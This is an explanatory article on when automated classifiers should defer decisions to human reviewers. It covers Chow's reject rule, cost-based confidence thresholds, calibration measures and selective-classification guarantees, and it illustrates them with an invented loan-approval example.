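# When Should an Algorithm Hand a Decision to a Human? Confidence, Consequence and Fairness as Rules for Deferral

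## What it means to defer a decision to a human

Deferral means passing a case from an automated classifier to a human, who makes the final decision. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loans to approve or refuse, benefit claims to pay or stop, scans to flag or clear, and posts to keep or remove. Most classifiers return an answer for every case, even when it is hardly better than a random guess. A system with deferral leaves some cases to a human reviewer, whom many research papers call an "expert" or "decision-maker".

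Deferring only some decisions is attractive because automated decisions are cheap and human reviewers' time is expensive. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), lists among the benefits better performance on the cases the model keeps and a saving of human time. Whether a system achieves these benefits depends on which cases it defers and how well the reviewer decides them.

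### Scores, cut-offs and the option to pass

A classifier with two possible outputs usually computes a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a case belongs to the positive class, and then compares the score with a cut-off. For a lender, the positive class might be applicants who will repay. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves an applicant who scores 0.93 and also one who scores 0.51, even though the classifier estimates that the second applicant is almost as likely to default as to repay.

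Confidence is the model's own estimate of the probability that its prediction is right, which is slightly different from the score. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a score of p, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A score of 0.93 gives an approval with 93% confidence, and a score of 0.10 gives a refusal with 90% confidence.

The simplest way to add deferral is to replace the single cut-off with two. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) describes a version in which the system decides "negative" below the lower cut-off and "positive" at or above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. If the lender sets its cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, it defers whenever confidence is below 80%, the confidence threshold (apart from cases exactly on a cut-off). The two cut-offs need not be symmetric. A lender that fears bad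 loans more than lost customers might approve automatically only at 0.9 or above.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, set out the general arrangement, which has two stages. The model goes first and returns either a decision or a PASS. A decision stands as it is. After a PASS, the reviewer makes a decision of their own. Write s = 1 for a PASS and s = 0 otherwise, and the final decision is

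Ŷ = (1 − s) · Ŷ_model + s · Ŷ_reviewer.

One of the two terms is always zero, so each decision comes entirely from the model or entirely from the reviewer. The reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as something the applicant said on the phone. The reviewer may also be biased or inconsistent, and Madras and colleagues assume that whoever trains the model can adapt it to the reviewer but cannot change the reviewer.

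Much of the literature uses "reject" for what is called PASS in this arrangement. A "rejected" application in that sense is one for which the model gives no prediction. It doesn't mean that the applicant was turned down.

The idea of deferring a decision to a human is almost seventy years old. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), he let the machine either identify a character or reject it as ambiguous, and penalized a misreading more than a rejection because undetected errors were the worst. He worked out the general relation between error rate and rejection rate in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Madras and colleagues later trained the model to account for the reviewer's own accuracy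 and called this learning to defer. More recently, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines how a skewed selection of deferred cases affects the people who judge them.

### Deferral, advice, sign-off and appeal

People often describe all of these as having a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define that human as an individual who takes part in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This definition covers the doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, the pilot who trades tasks with an autopilot and the commander who declines to engage a recommended target. It also covers people who achieve nothing, because the legal scholars deliberately did not require the human to be effective. Deferral is one such arrangement, and it differs from the others in who picks the cases and whose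 decision stands.

When a model only advises, it supplies information and the human decides every case, as when a judge reads a risk score before a bail hearing. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, study a selective form of advice that can look like deferral. Their policy picks the cases in which a person sees extra information, such as a model's prediction, by estimating how much the information would lower that person's expected error. The person still decides every case and may ignore what the policy shows. In two user studies, the policy did as well as or better than participants who chose for themselves when to see the information, but its advantage varied with the task. Giacchetta and colleagues suspect that people follow advice less when they haven't asked for it. A deferral system avoids this difficulty on the cases the model keeps, because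 the model's answer stands without a person's agreement, but this also means that nobody is in a position to catch its mistakes.

Sign-off puts a human between the model and every outcome. The model proposes, and nothing takes effect until someone approves or changes the proposal. This saves less labour than deferral unless the human hurries, and a human who hurries may end up as a rubber stamp. In the two-stage arrangement the reviewer sees fewer cases and has no proposal to approve. (Real systems can blur the line. If the reviewer's screen shows the model's score, the deferred cases come with advice attached.)

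An appeal comes after the decision and has to be started by the person affected, so it is a poor substitute for deferral as a way of finding errors. A refused applicant may not know that the refusal was a mistake, or may not have time to fight it, while an applicant who gets a loan they cannot repay has little reason to complain at the time. A lender can use both deferral and appeals.

### Three rules for choosing the cases

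The most common rule uses the model's confidence to judge whether it is likely to be wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two sources of error, ambiguity and novelty. In ambiguous cases, some applicants with near-identical files repay and others default, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. A novel applicant resembles nobody in the training data, perhaps because they arrived from abroad last month. Confidence scores deal with ambiguity better than novelty. Many standard classifiers learn only where the boundary between the classes runs, not how unusual a case is, so they can still give a very strange application high confidence.

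A significance trigger defers a decision based on how much the outcome matters to the person affected, regardless of the model's confidence. Suppose the model would refuse two applications, each with 97% confidence, one for a small overdraft and the other for a loan that would prevent an eviction. A confidence threshold of 80% sends neither to a reviewer, but a significance trigger can send the second. One reason to do so may be accuracy, since even a rare mistake can be terrible. Crootof and colleagues also include protecting the dignity of the person affected and providing accountability among the roles of a human in the loop, alongside correcting errors. A reviewer might serve those first two purposes without being more accurate than the model.

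In fairness-driven deferral, the system chooses which cases to hand to a human so that some statistical measure, such as the error rate, becomes more equal between groups, such as men and women. This can backfire, because deferral replaces the model's errors with the reviewer's, and the reviewer may be more biased than the model.

Several such measures exist, and they can give conflicting results. For example, a fictitious lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. A false positive here is an approved applicant who would default, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid.

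| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| False positives | 4 | 10 |
| False negatives | 8 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Approvals that are right | 72 of 76 (95%) | 45 of 55 (82%) |
| Refusals that are right | 16 of 24 (67%) | 40 of 45 (89%) |

The lender satisfies equalized odds because its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in both groups. The last two rows give the predictive values, the shares of positive and negative decisions that turn out to be right, which differ widely between the groups. One refusal in three is a mistake in group A, against one in nine in group B. This is because the groups repay at different rates. Anyone who defers cases to improve fairness therefore has to say which measure of fairness they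 mean. The table also assumes we know whether the people refused would have repaid, which a real lender does not.

### A running example: 1,000 loan applications

The next example is also fictitious and uses round figures. A lender receives 1,000 applications, which fall into three bands by how hard they are for its model to assess.

| Band | Applications | Model's error rate | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
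| Easy | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Middling | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Hard | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 16.5% | 165 |

Each error costs 1 unit, whether it is a bad loan or a lost customer, and each review costs 0.1. Full automation therefore costs 165 units. Sending every application to a reviewer costs 100 units, plus 1 for every mistake the reviewers make.

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, the deferral rate is the share it hands to a human, and selective error is the error rate on the cases it decides. If the lender defers the hard band, coverage is 80% and the model makes 85 errors on the 800 applications it keeps, a selective error of 10.6%. If the lender also defers the middling band, coverage drops to 50% and selective error to 5%. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that high coverage and low selective error compete, because a model can improve its accuracy by keeping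 only the cases it is surest of, but is no use if it hardly ever decides anything.

In practice the lender can't see the bands and must rely on the model's confidence. That works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so about eight in ten predictions made with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated model would report average confidence of 95%, 80% and 60% in the three bands. If a model instead reported 90% for every hard application, it would still make the same 80 errors on them, but a confidence threshold of 80% would no longer catch any of those errors.

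Selective error leaves out whatever happens after the PASS. System error is the error rate over all final decisions, the model's and the reviewer's together:

system error = coverage × selective error + deferral rate × reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases.

Suppose the lender defers the middling and hard bands, 500 applications in all, and the reviewers get 30% of them wrong. The model makes 25 errors on the 500 applications it keeps, and the reviewers make 150. Selective error is only 5%, but system error is 17.5%, which is worse than the 16.5% of full automation. The total cost is 225 units, 175 for errors and 50 for reviews. With perfect reviewers, selective error would still be 5%, but system error would be 2.5%. Murić and Minton assume perfect reviewers in their calculations, which keeps the mathematics simple but leaves out the effect of reviewer errors.

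The error rate in the formula should be the reviewer's rate on the deferred cases. A loan officer who gets 10% of all applications wrong may do much worse on the deferred ones, because the model has already decided the easy cases.

Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the belief that adding a human must help, after lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". In their example, US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. People may well deal with unexpected obstacles better than software does, but not when they have less than a second to react.

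The lender's reviewers have more time, but they lower the system error only if they make fewer than the 140 errors the model would have made on the 500 deferred applications, a rate of 28%. To also cover the cost of their time, they must make fewer than 90 errors, a rate below 18%.

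## Setting a confidence threshold

Suppose the fictitious lender's reviewers get 15% of cases wrong, whether easy, middling or hard. If they review the 500 middling and hard applications, they make 75 errors. That is under the limit of 90, so the lender saves money compared with full automation. It would save twice as much by giving them only the 200 hard ones. Comparing the cost of deciding with the cost of deferring for each application shows why.

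### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1 and let deferring a case cost d. Take one application, on which the model has confidence c. If the model decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost is 1 − c. If the lender defers, the cost is d. Deferring is cheaper when

1 − c > d, which is the same as c < 1 − d.

The confidence threshold is therefore 1 − d. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, so if the lender makes the cheaper choice on every case, it also gets the cheapest total. (This assumes that deferring one application doesn't make it dearer to defer another, which is false once reviewers have a queue.)

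With two classes, confidence never falls below 50%, so if d is 0.5 or more, the lender should never defer anything.

For a lender with human reviewers, d is the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Here d = 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25, so the threshold is 75%. The model should decide easy and middling applications, because its error rates on them are 5% and 20%, both below 25%. The lender should defer hard applications, where the model's error rate is 40%.

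| Applications deferred | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| 200 hard | 85 | 30 | 20 | 135 |
| 200 hard, 300 middling | 25 | 75 | 50 | 150 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 250 |

Deferring the middling band as well reduces mistakes from 115 to 100, but the lender spends 30 units on the extra reviews to avoid only 15 errors, worth 1 unit each. A lender that looked only at system error would defer 500 applications, but it would defer only 200 if it also counted the reviewers' time.

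*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any number of classes and any set of losses for errors. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss is greater than the loss from deferring. Researchers still use Chow's rule as the standard of optimal rejection, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

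The derivation treats the model's confidence as the true probability that its prediction is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. But an error does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of a cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the penalty for deferral is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability of the positive class is above 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision.

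### When one kind of mistake costs more

A bad loan usually costs a lender more than a lost customer. Let a false positive (a bad loan) cost A and a false negative (a lost customer) cost B, and let p be the probability that the applicant will repay. There are now three expected costs to compare:

- approving costs (1 − p) × A
- refusing costs p × B
- deferring costs d.

Approving is cheaper than deferring when p is above 1 − d/A, and refusing is cheaper than deferring when p is below d/B. The lender defers the cases in between. If both mistakes cost 1 and d is 0.25, the lender defers when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is equivalent to the earlier 75% confidence threshold.

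Now suppose a bad loan costs 4 and a lost customer still costs 1. Deferral also becomes more expensive, because a bad loan costs 4 when a reviewer approves it too. For an applicant with a score of 0.4, deferral costs 0.1 + 0.15 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4) = 0.52, while refusing costs only 0.4. Repeating this calculation for every score gives a deferral band from 0.48 to 0.93. If the lender applied the higher cost to its model's mistakes but not to its reviewers', d would stay at 0.25 and the band would run from 0.25 to 0.94. The lender would then send reviewers applications with scores between 0.25 and 0.48 that it should refuse.

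Sometimes the best rule has no rejection band. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes from the records of 768 women, then calculated the best cut-offs for seven combinations of penalties for errors and rejections and rewards for correct diagnoses. In four combinations, the network's guess had a better expected value than a rejection even for the most doubtful patient, so no cases were rejected. Across the other three, he doubled the penalties for errors each time, and the band for the same network widened from 0.20–0.25 to 0.10–0.70 and then to 0.10–0.90.

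In those three combinations, rejection also improved the results on test data, though Tortorella had only about 150 patients left after training and split them between setting the cut-offs and testing them. He set the cut-offs using the network's true and false positive rates on past cases, without treating its scores as exact probabilities. In theory, this method is equivalent to Chow's rule, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites research in which it did better on real data, where nobody knows the exact probabilities.

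### The curve of error against coverage

Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective error. Plotting selective error against coverage for all thresholds gives the error-coverage curve, which many papers call the risk-coverage curve. The lender's selective error falls from 16.5% at full coverage to 5% at 50% coverage.

Each additional deferral brings less benefit as more cases are deferred. Deferring the 200 hard applications prevents 80 model errors, or 0.4 per review. Deferring the 300 middling ones prevents 60, or 0.2 per review, and deferring the 500 easy ones prevents 25, or 0.05 per review. In general, the expected number of model errors prevented by one more deferral equals the model's probability of error on cases at the threshold. Chow's rule is to keep deferring until that probability falls to d.

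*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows that one can also calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the relation as an integral. The lender could count how many applications each threshold would defer and estimate 0.4 × 200 + 0.2 × 300 + 0.05 × 500 = 165 errors, years before it finds out who defaults. The estimate is right only if the model is calibrated.

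Researchers often compare models by the area under this curve, where a smaller area is better. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the average selective error when the target coverage is picked at random. A lender that intends to run at about 80% coverage should compare the models' selective error at that coverage, since the model with the smaller area can still have the higher error there. The curve contains no information about the reviewers, so the lender can't use it alone to choose a threshold.

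### Choosing a point by cost, by target error or by number of reviews

In 1957, Chow posed the problem in two ways, as minimizing the expected cost or as minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. A later version sets a target for selective error and maximizes coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The model decides when its expected cost on a case is below some threshold, the human decides when it is above, and cases exactly on the threshold may have to be split at random. The methods differ in where they put the threshold and in what one must know to set it.

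Choosing by cost requires the most information. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on abstention with two classes, lists the costs of correct decisions, errors and rejection. A lender also needs its reviewers' error rate to work out the cost of deferral. Franc and colleagues note that the costs may come in different units. A hospital, for example, would have to decide how many minutes of a radiologist's time a missed tumour is worth. If the costs are wrong, the threshold will be wrong too. If the lender's reviewers get 30% of the hard applications wrong instead of 15%, deferring one costs 0.4, the same as letting the model decide, and the lender's saving of 30 units disappears.

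A lender that sets a target for selective error doesn't have to put a price on anything, but it does have to know how accurate the model is on the cases the model keeps, which normally requires a sample of cases with known outcomes. Suppose the lender wants the model to be wrong on at most 8% of the applications it decides. The model can keep all 500 easy applications, with 25 errors, and 125 of the middling ones, with another 25, which makes 50 errors in 625, or 8%. The lender defers the hard band and the other 175 middling applications, which it has to pick at random because all the middling ones have the same confidence. The total cost is 143.75 units, more than the minimum of 135.

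A target for selective error is an average, so the model can keep some riskier cases if the easy ones are very safe. At a target of 8%, the 125 middling applicants whose cases the model keeps still face a 20% chance of a mistake. A confidence threshold of 92% would instead send all the middling applications to reviewers and bring selective error down to 5%. The lender can also meet the error target by deferring cases to people who are worse at them than the model.

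The easiest way to set the threshold is by the number of reviews available. If both kinds of error cost the same, the lender can rank the applications by confidence and defer those with the lowest confidence until no reviews are left, without knowing prices or outcomes. If the errors cost different amounts, it also needs to know those costs. With room for 300 reviews, it defers the 200 hard applications and 100 middling ones, at a total cost of 140 units. That is 5 more than if it had left the last 100 reviews unused.

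Those 100 reviews are a waste if the lender pays by the review, and it should then stop at 200. If the reviewers are on a salary and would otherwise have nothing to do, the 0.1 per review is already spent and only their mistakes count. They would make 15 errors on the 100 middling applications, against the model's 20, so the lender should have them do these reviews. A fixed number of reviews can also be too low. If 400 hard applications arrive instead of 200, a limit of 300 reviews leaves 100 of them with the model, even though deferring each one would save money.

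### A framework for setting two cut-offs on a review budget

Murić and Minton work out how to set the lower and upper cut-offs when an organization can review only a fixed number of cases. If reviewers are perfect and scores are perfectly calibrated, reviewing a case with score p removes an expected error of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this is largest at 0.5. To get as many decisions right as possible, the organization should therefore review the cases nearest to 0.5, with the two cut-offs at equal distances on either side.

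If the aim is a high F1 score, the best deferral band may not be symmetric around 0.5, because the best single cut-off for F1 is generally below 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of positive decisions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the system finds) and does not count true negatives.

Murić and Minton tested their framework only on simulated scores. They drew 10,000 scores from a distribution with one peak near 0 and another near 1, a shape they had seen in their software for matching duplicate records. They tried 900 pairs of cut-offs and repeated each simulation 100 times. With peaks of equal size and a review budget of 20%, the best F1 was about 0.93. Their distribution implies an F1 of roughly 0.88 without review, so 2,000 error-free reviews raised F1 by about 0.05. Beyond a moderate number of reviews, more reviews added little. Precision rose quickly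 and levelled off, while recall improved more slowly.

The framework's formal objective counts only true positives, so a lender should be careful about copying it. The upper cut-off does not affect that count, because a good applicant above the lower cut-off is a true positive whether the model or a perfect reviewer approves them. A lender could approve everyone above the lower cut-off without any review and score just as well, however many bad loans it made. Murić and Minton mention in a footnote that one can count all correct decisions instead, which would suit a lender better.

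They also conclude that less confident models need much more review, after comparing scores mostly near 1 with scores mostly near 0. But a score near 0 is a confident negative, and the two simulated distributions are mirror images, so they show equal confidence. The distributions differ in the number of positives, which affects F1.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Raising the threshold doesn't always make the decisions the model keeps more accurate. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studies this for systems that rank options, such as film recommenders and hospital triage queues. The system acts on its prediction if confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise falls back on a safe default, such as human review or a list of the most popular films.

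The theorem is that accuracy on the kept cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is on all the cases above that range. The proof is short. If the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the system drops the cases in between. Its accuracy before the change was a weighted average of its accuracy on the dropped cases and on the remaining ones, so accuracy falls exactly when the system was right more often on the dropped cases than on the remaining ones.

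Doku admits that this amounts to requiring that accuracy rise with confidence, and puts more weight on the practical test that follows from it. The test is to sort past cases into bins by confidence before using a threshold, and check whether accuracy rises from bin to bin.

In one test, the task was to assign each of 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily across five confidence bins, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest.

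| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The system passes the test but would save little labour, because the hospital would have to send 97% of cases to people to get 93% accuracy on the rest. When there are no inversions, a higher threshold will improve accuracy, but there may still be no threshold worth using.

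The clearest failure came from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Doku trained a model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, measuring confidence by the number of past ratings for the user or the film, whichever was smaller. When the system dropped the least confident 10% of its predictions, its root-mean-square error (how far predicted ratings are from real ones) fell from 1.027 to 1.021. When it dropped 25%, the error rose to 1.035, worse than dropping nothing. For new users, however, the error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012.

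According to Doku, a count of past ratings measures how much data is missing but not how much people's tastes have changed. Resetting the threshold on more recent data didn't help, because the cases were already in the wrong order. Doku got better results by training five copies of the model from different random starts and using their disagreement as a sign of doubt. The error then fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal along the way. A lender could make the same mistake by placing the most confidence in customers with long account histories, even if some of them have recently lost their jobs.

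Doku also reports results from three shopping and advertising datasets, but these are weaker evidence for deferral because the outcome was whether a visitor bought or clicked on something, not whether a prediction was correct. One of the datasets does show an inversion that could be repaired. With hand-picked weights, 9.3% of low-confidence visitors converted, compared with 6.9% of medium-confidence ones. A trained model using the same information put the groups in the right order.

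All of these tests used past data, and the evidence that changing tastes break the method comes mainly from the one set of film ratings. The theorem also covers only the cases that the system decides itself.

### Why there is no standard threshold

Thresholds of 90% and 95% have no general justification, although they sound careful. Under Chow's rule, 95% is right if an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, and 90% is right if it is 10 times as bad. For the fictitious lender, an error is 4 times as bad, so the right threshold is 75%.

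If this lender copied a 90% threshold from another company, it would defer 500 applications and pay 150 units instead of 135. Because each review costs 0.1, a 90% threshold would be right only if the reviewers never made a mistake, and a 95% threshold would be too high even then. If the lender set the threshold slightly above 95%, it would defer every application and pay 250 units, far more than it would pay without reviewers.

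Medical researchers make the same point about the level of risk at which a doctor should start treatment. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* gives the example of statins, which lower the risk of heart disease and which some guidance suggests starting at a threshold of 7.5% risk. With a calibrated model, that threshold implies that missing someone who will develop the disease is about 12 times worse than treating someone who won't. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* sets out the reasoning. A doctor who treats everyone above 7.5% and nobody below it must be indifferent about whether to treat a patient at exactly 7.5%. A clinic that adopts the threshold also adopts this judgement about relative harm, whether or not its doctors and patients would agree with it.

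Two organizations with identical costs can safely share a threshold only if confidence means the same thing in both models. They also can't expect it to produce the same workload. Doku's threshold of 0.8 left 97% of hospital stays to people, whereas the lender's model averages at least 80% confidence in bands that contain 80% of its applications. Doku warns that thresholds may not transfer even between two sets of medical records. He found a correlation of only 0.16 between the distributions of care pathways in the hospital data and in a synthetic set of insurance claims.

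## Checking whether the confidence score can be trusted

Chow's rule treats a confidence of 90% as a 90% chance of being right. Suppose a lender lets its model decide 400 applications that all score 90%, because it is willing to accept a 10% error rate. If the model is right on only 75% of them, it makes 100 mistakes instead of 40. The lender can detect this only by comparing the model's scores with what happened to past applicants.

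### Measuring calibration

The usual check is a reliability table. The lender takes held-out cases, which have known outcomes and were not used to train the model, and sorts them into bins by confidence. It then compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions.

Suppose the model in the running example is overconfident. It still makes 165 errors on the 1,000 applications, but its reliability table (with invented figures) looks like this:

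| Band | Applications | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 99.99% | 95% | 5.0 |
| Middling | 300 | 98.5% | 80% | 18.5 |
| Hard | 200 | 77.1% | 60% | 17.1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 18.5 + 0.2 × 17.1 = 11.5 percentage points. Researchers often use ten bins of equal width, as Kim and Kang (2026) do in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

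The right threshold for this lender is still 75%, but every application now scores above it. The lender therefore defers nothing and pays 165 units instead of 135. The hard band does all of this damage. The gap in the middling band is larger and adds more to the ECE, but it is harmless at this threshold, because the model should decide those applications anyway. A lender should therefore look at the bins near its threshold as well as at the average. (An average over all applicants can also hide confident errors that fall mostly on one group.)

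Scores can also be too low. In the hospital data that Doku used, 424 stays had a confidence between 65% and 82%, and the system assigned 86% of them to the right care pathway. Doku's score combined two measures and was not a true probability. If a hospital had treated it as a probability and set a threshold of 85%, it would have sent all 424 stays to people, even though the system's accuracy on them was above that threshold.

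### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a single number, T. With two classes, it turns the confidence into odds and takes the T-th root. The hard applications have a confidence of 77.1%, or odds of 3.375 to 1. With T = 3, the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The same T takes the middling band from 64 to 1 down to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the easy band from 6,859 to 1 down to 19 to 1, or 95%. One temperature fits all three bands exactly only because the figures are invented. On real data some error usually remains. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) chooses T in the standard way, by taking the value that makes the known outcomes of a held-out set most probable.

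Isotonic regression replaces each score with the accuracy observed on held-out cases, but never lets the corrected score fall as the original score rises. Where the observed accuracy does fall, the method pools the neighbouring cases. Suppose the model was right on 82 of 100 cases scored at 80%, but on only 74 of 100 scored at 90%. Isotonic regression gives all 200 cases a confidence of 78%. Because it has no fixed formula, it can correct more complicated errors than temperature scaling can, but it needs more data, since in a small sample it will follow chance variations.

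Neither method can reverse the ranking of two cases. Sun and colleagues point out that a score with only four values still offers only four thresholds after recalibration. Isotonic regression may leave even fewer. If there is an inversion zone, it gives the cases on both sides the same score. That score matches their average accuracy, but the lender can't use it to decide which of them to defer.

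Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the lender could instead raise the threshold on the raw scores from 75% to 96.4%. This defers the same applications as rescaling the scores with T = 3 and keeping the threshold at 75%.

### Calibrated scores that don't find the errors

Now suppose that a model gives each of the 1,000 applications a confidence of 83.5% and is right on 835 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, but any threshold defers either all the applications or none. If the lender picks 200 at random for review, it can expect to catch 33 of the model's errors. If it can identify the hard band, it catches 80.

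A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that is useless for deferral, such as the constant score, gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The three-band model gets 0.75 whether or not it is overconfident, because recalibrating it doesn't change the order of its scores. For deferral, the overconfident model is better than the constant score, since the lender can recalibrate it.

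Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that ECE alone can be misleading. They replaced the confidence scores of a language model, Qwen3-32B, with random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers had an ECE of 22.3 points, slightly better than the 23.5 points for the model's stated confidence, but their AUROC was 0.48, against 0.66 for the stated confidence.

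### Which uncertainty a reviewer can reduce

A confidence of 60% may mean that the model lacks information or that the outcome itself is close to random. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if it comes from variation in the outcomes themselves. In their example, one student reliably gets the same score on a test, while another's score depends on what is happening at home. A larger sample of students may show how widely such scores vary, but it can't show what will be happening at home when the second student takes the test.

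A reviewer can often supply missing information, for example by asking the applicant for a payslip. Reviewers may also help with cases unlike those in the model's training data, though these may be unfamiliar to the reviewer too. A loan officer who can read a foreign credit report, for instance, can assess an applicant from abroad. But no reviewer can find out whether a healthy applicant will fall ill next year.

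Whether a case is ambiguous depends on the information given to the model. The model can't tell apart two applicants with identical files, but a reviewer who phones both and learns that one has just lost a job may be able to. The decision to defer should therefore depend on whether the reviewer can get relevant information or knowledge that the model doesn't have.

The fictitious lender's model gets 40% of the hard applications wrong, while its reviewers get 15% wrong. That is possible only if at least 25 of the model's 40 percentage points of error come from things a reviewer can find out or understand. If all 40 came from chance, the reviewers would make 80 errors on the 200 applications, as the model does, and the lender would have spent 20 units on reviews without reducing errors.

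The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure separately because a lender can't give the same person the same loan many times and count the defaults. Some researchers train several models and use their disagreement as an estimate. Rosenblatt and Witter compared such methods on five public datasets with a simpler one, which learns the probability p of the outcome and takes √(p(1 − p)) as the uncertainty. The simpler method was better calibrated than the ensembles and less sensitive to training settings. But it gives high uncertainty whenever p is near 50%, whatever the cause. To pick cases that a reviewer can help with, a lender also needs direct signs of missing knowledge, such as blank fields or a lack of similar past applicants.

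### Guarantees from held-out cases

A lender can also set its threshold without relying on calibration, by choosing one at which the model made few enough errors on held-out cases. But if it tries many thresholds and takes the lowest one that meets its target, it will tend to pick one that met the target by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using 200 held-out cases and a 5% target for selective error. The error on new cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

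The remedy is to allow for luck. Suppose the lender fixes one threshold in advance, and the model makes no errors on the 22 held-out cases above it. If the true error rate were 10%, the probability of 22 right decisions in a row would be 0.9²², or just under 10%. The lender can then claim that selective error is below 10%, using a method that goes wrong at most one time in ten. If it tries 200 thresholds, it has 200 chances to be lucky, so it must cut the permitted probability of a lucky run at each threshold from 10% to 0.05%. Zhou and Wang calculate that it then needs 73 cases without an error to claim selective error below 10%, or 149 to claim it is below 5%.

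When there are some errors, the same reasoning gives an upper bound b. For x errors on k kept cases, b is the error rate at which the probability of seeing x errors or fewer is exactly δ, the permitted chance of failure:

Σ (from j = 0 to x) of C(k, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(k − j) = δ.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this bound in a search called selection with guaranteed risk. The search sorts the held-out cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps, so the search has to divide δ by only 13.

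They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. With a target of 1% error and a 99.9% probability of meeting it, the system kept 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The network is now outdated, but the exact bound is still in use. *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies it to image classifiers, using 250 to 1,000 held-out images, and chooses the threshold that keeps the most cases among those whose bound meets the target.

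These methods work even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, as long as the scores rank the cases usefully. If they don't, the system still meets its error target, but coverage falls sharply. Zhou and Wang tried to certify detectors that listen for faulty machines and whose AUROC was 0.65 or less. With error targets of up to 20%, the certified systems decided almost no cases themselves.

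Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead of giving a bound that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a lender has 999 held-out applications and wants wrong automatic decisions to make up at most 10% of all applications, including the deferred ones. The method counts the errors on the held-out applications, adds one in case the model gets the next application wrong, and divides by 1,000. It uses the lowest threshold at which the result is at most 10%, which allows 99 errors on the held-out applications.

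This works if the loss can never rise as the threshold rises. The share of all applications decided wrongly meets that condition, because deferring more cases can only remove errors. Selective error doesn't, because it can rise when there is an inversion zone. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, includes a proof that the guarantee can fail badly for losses that can rise with the threshold.

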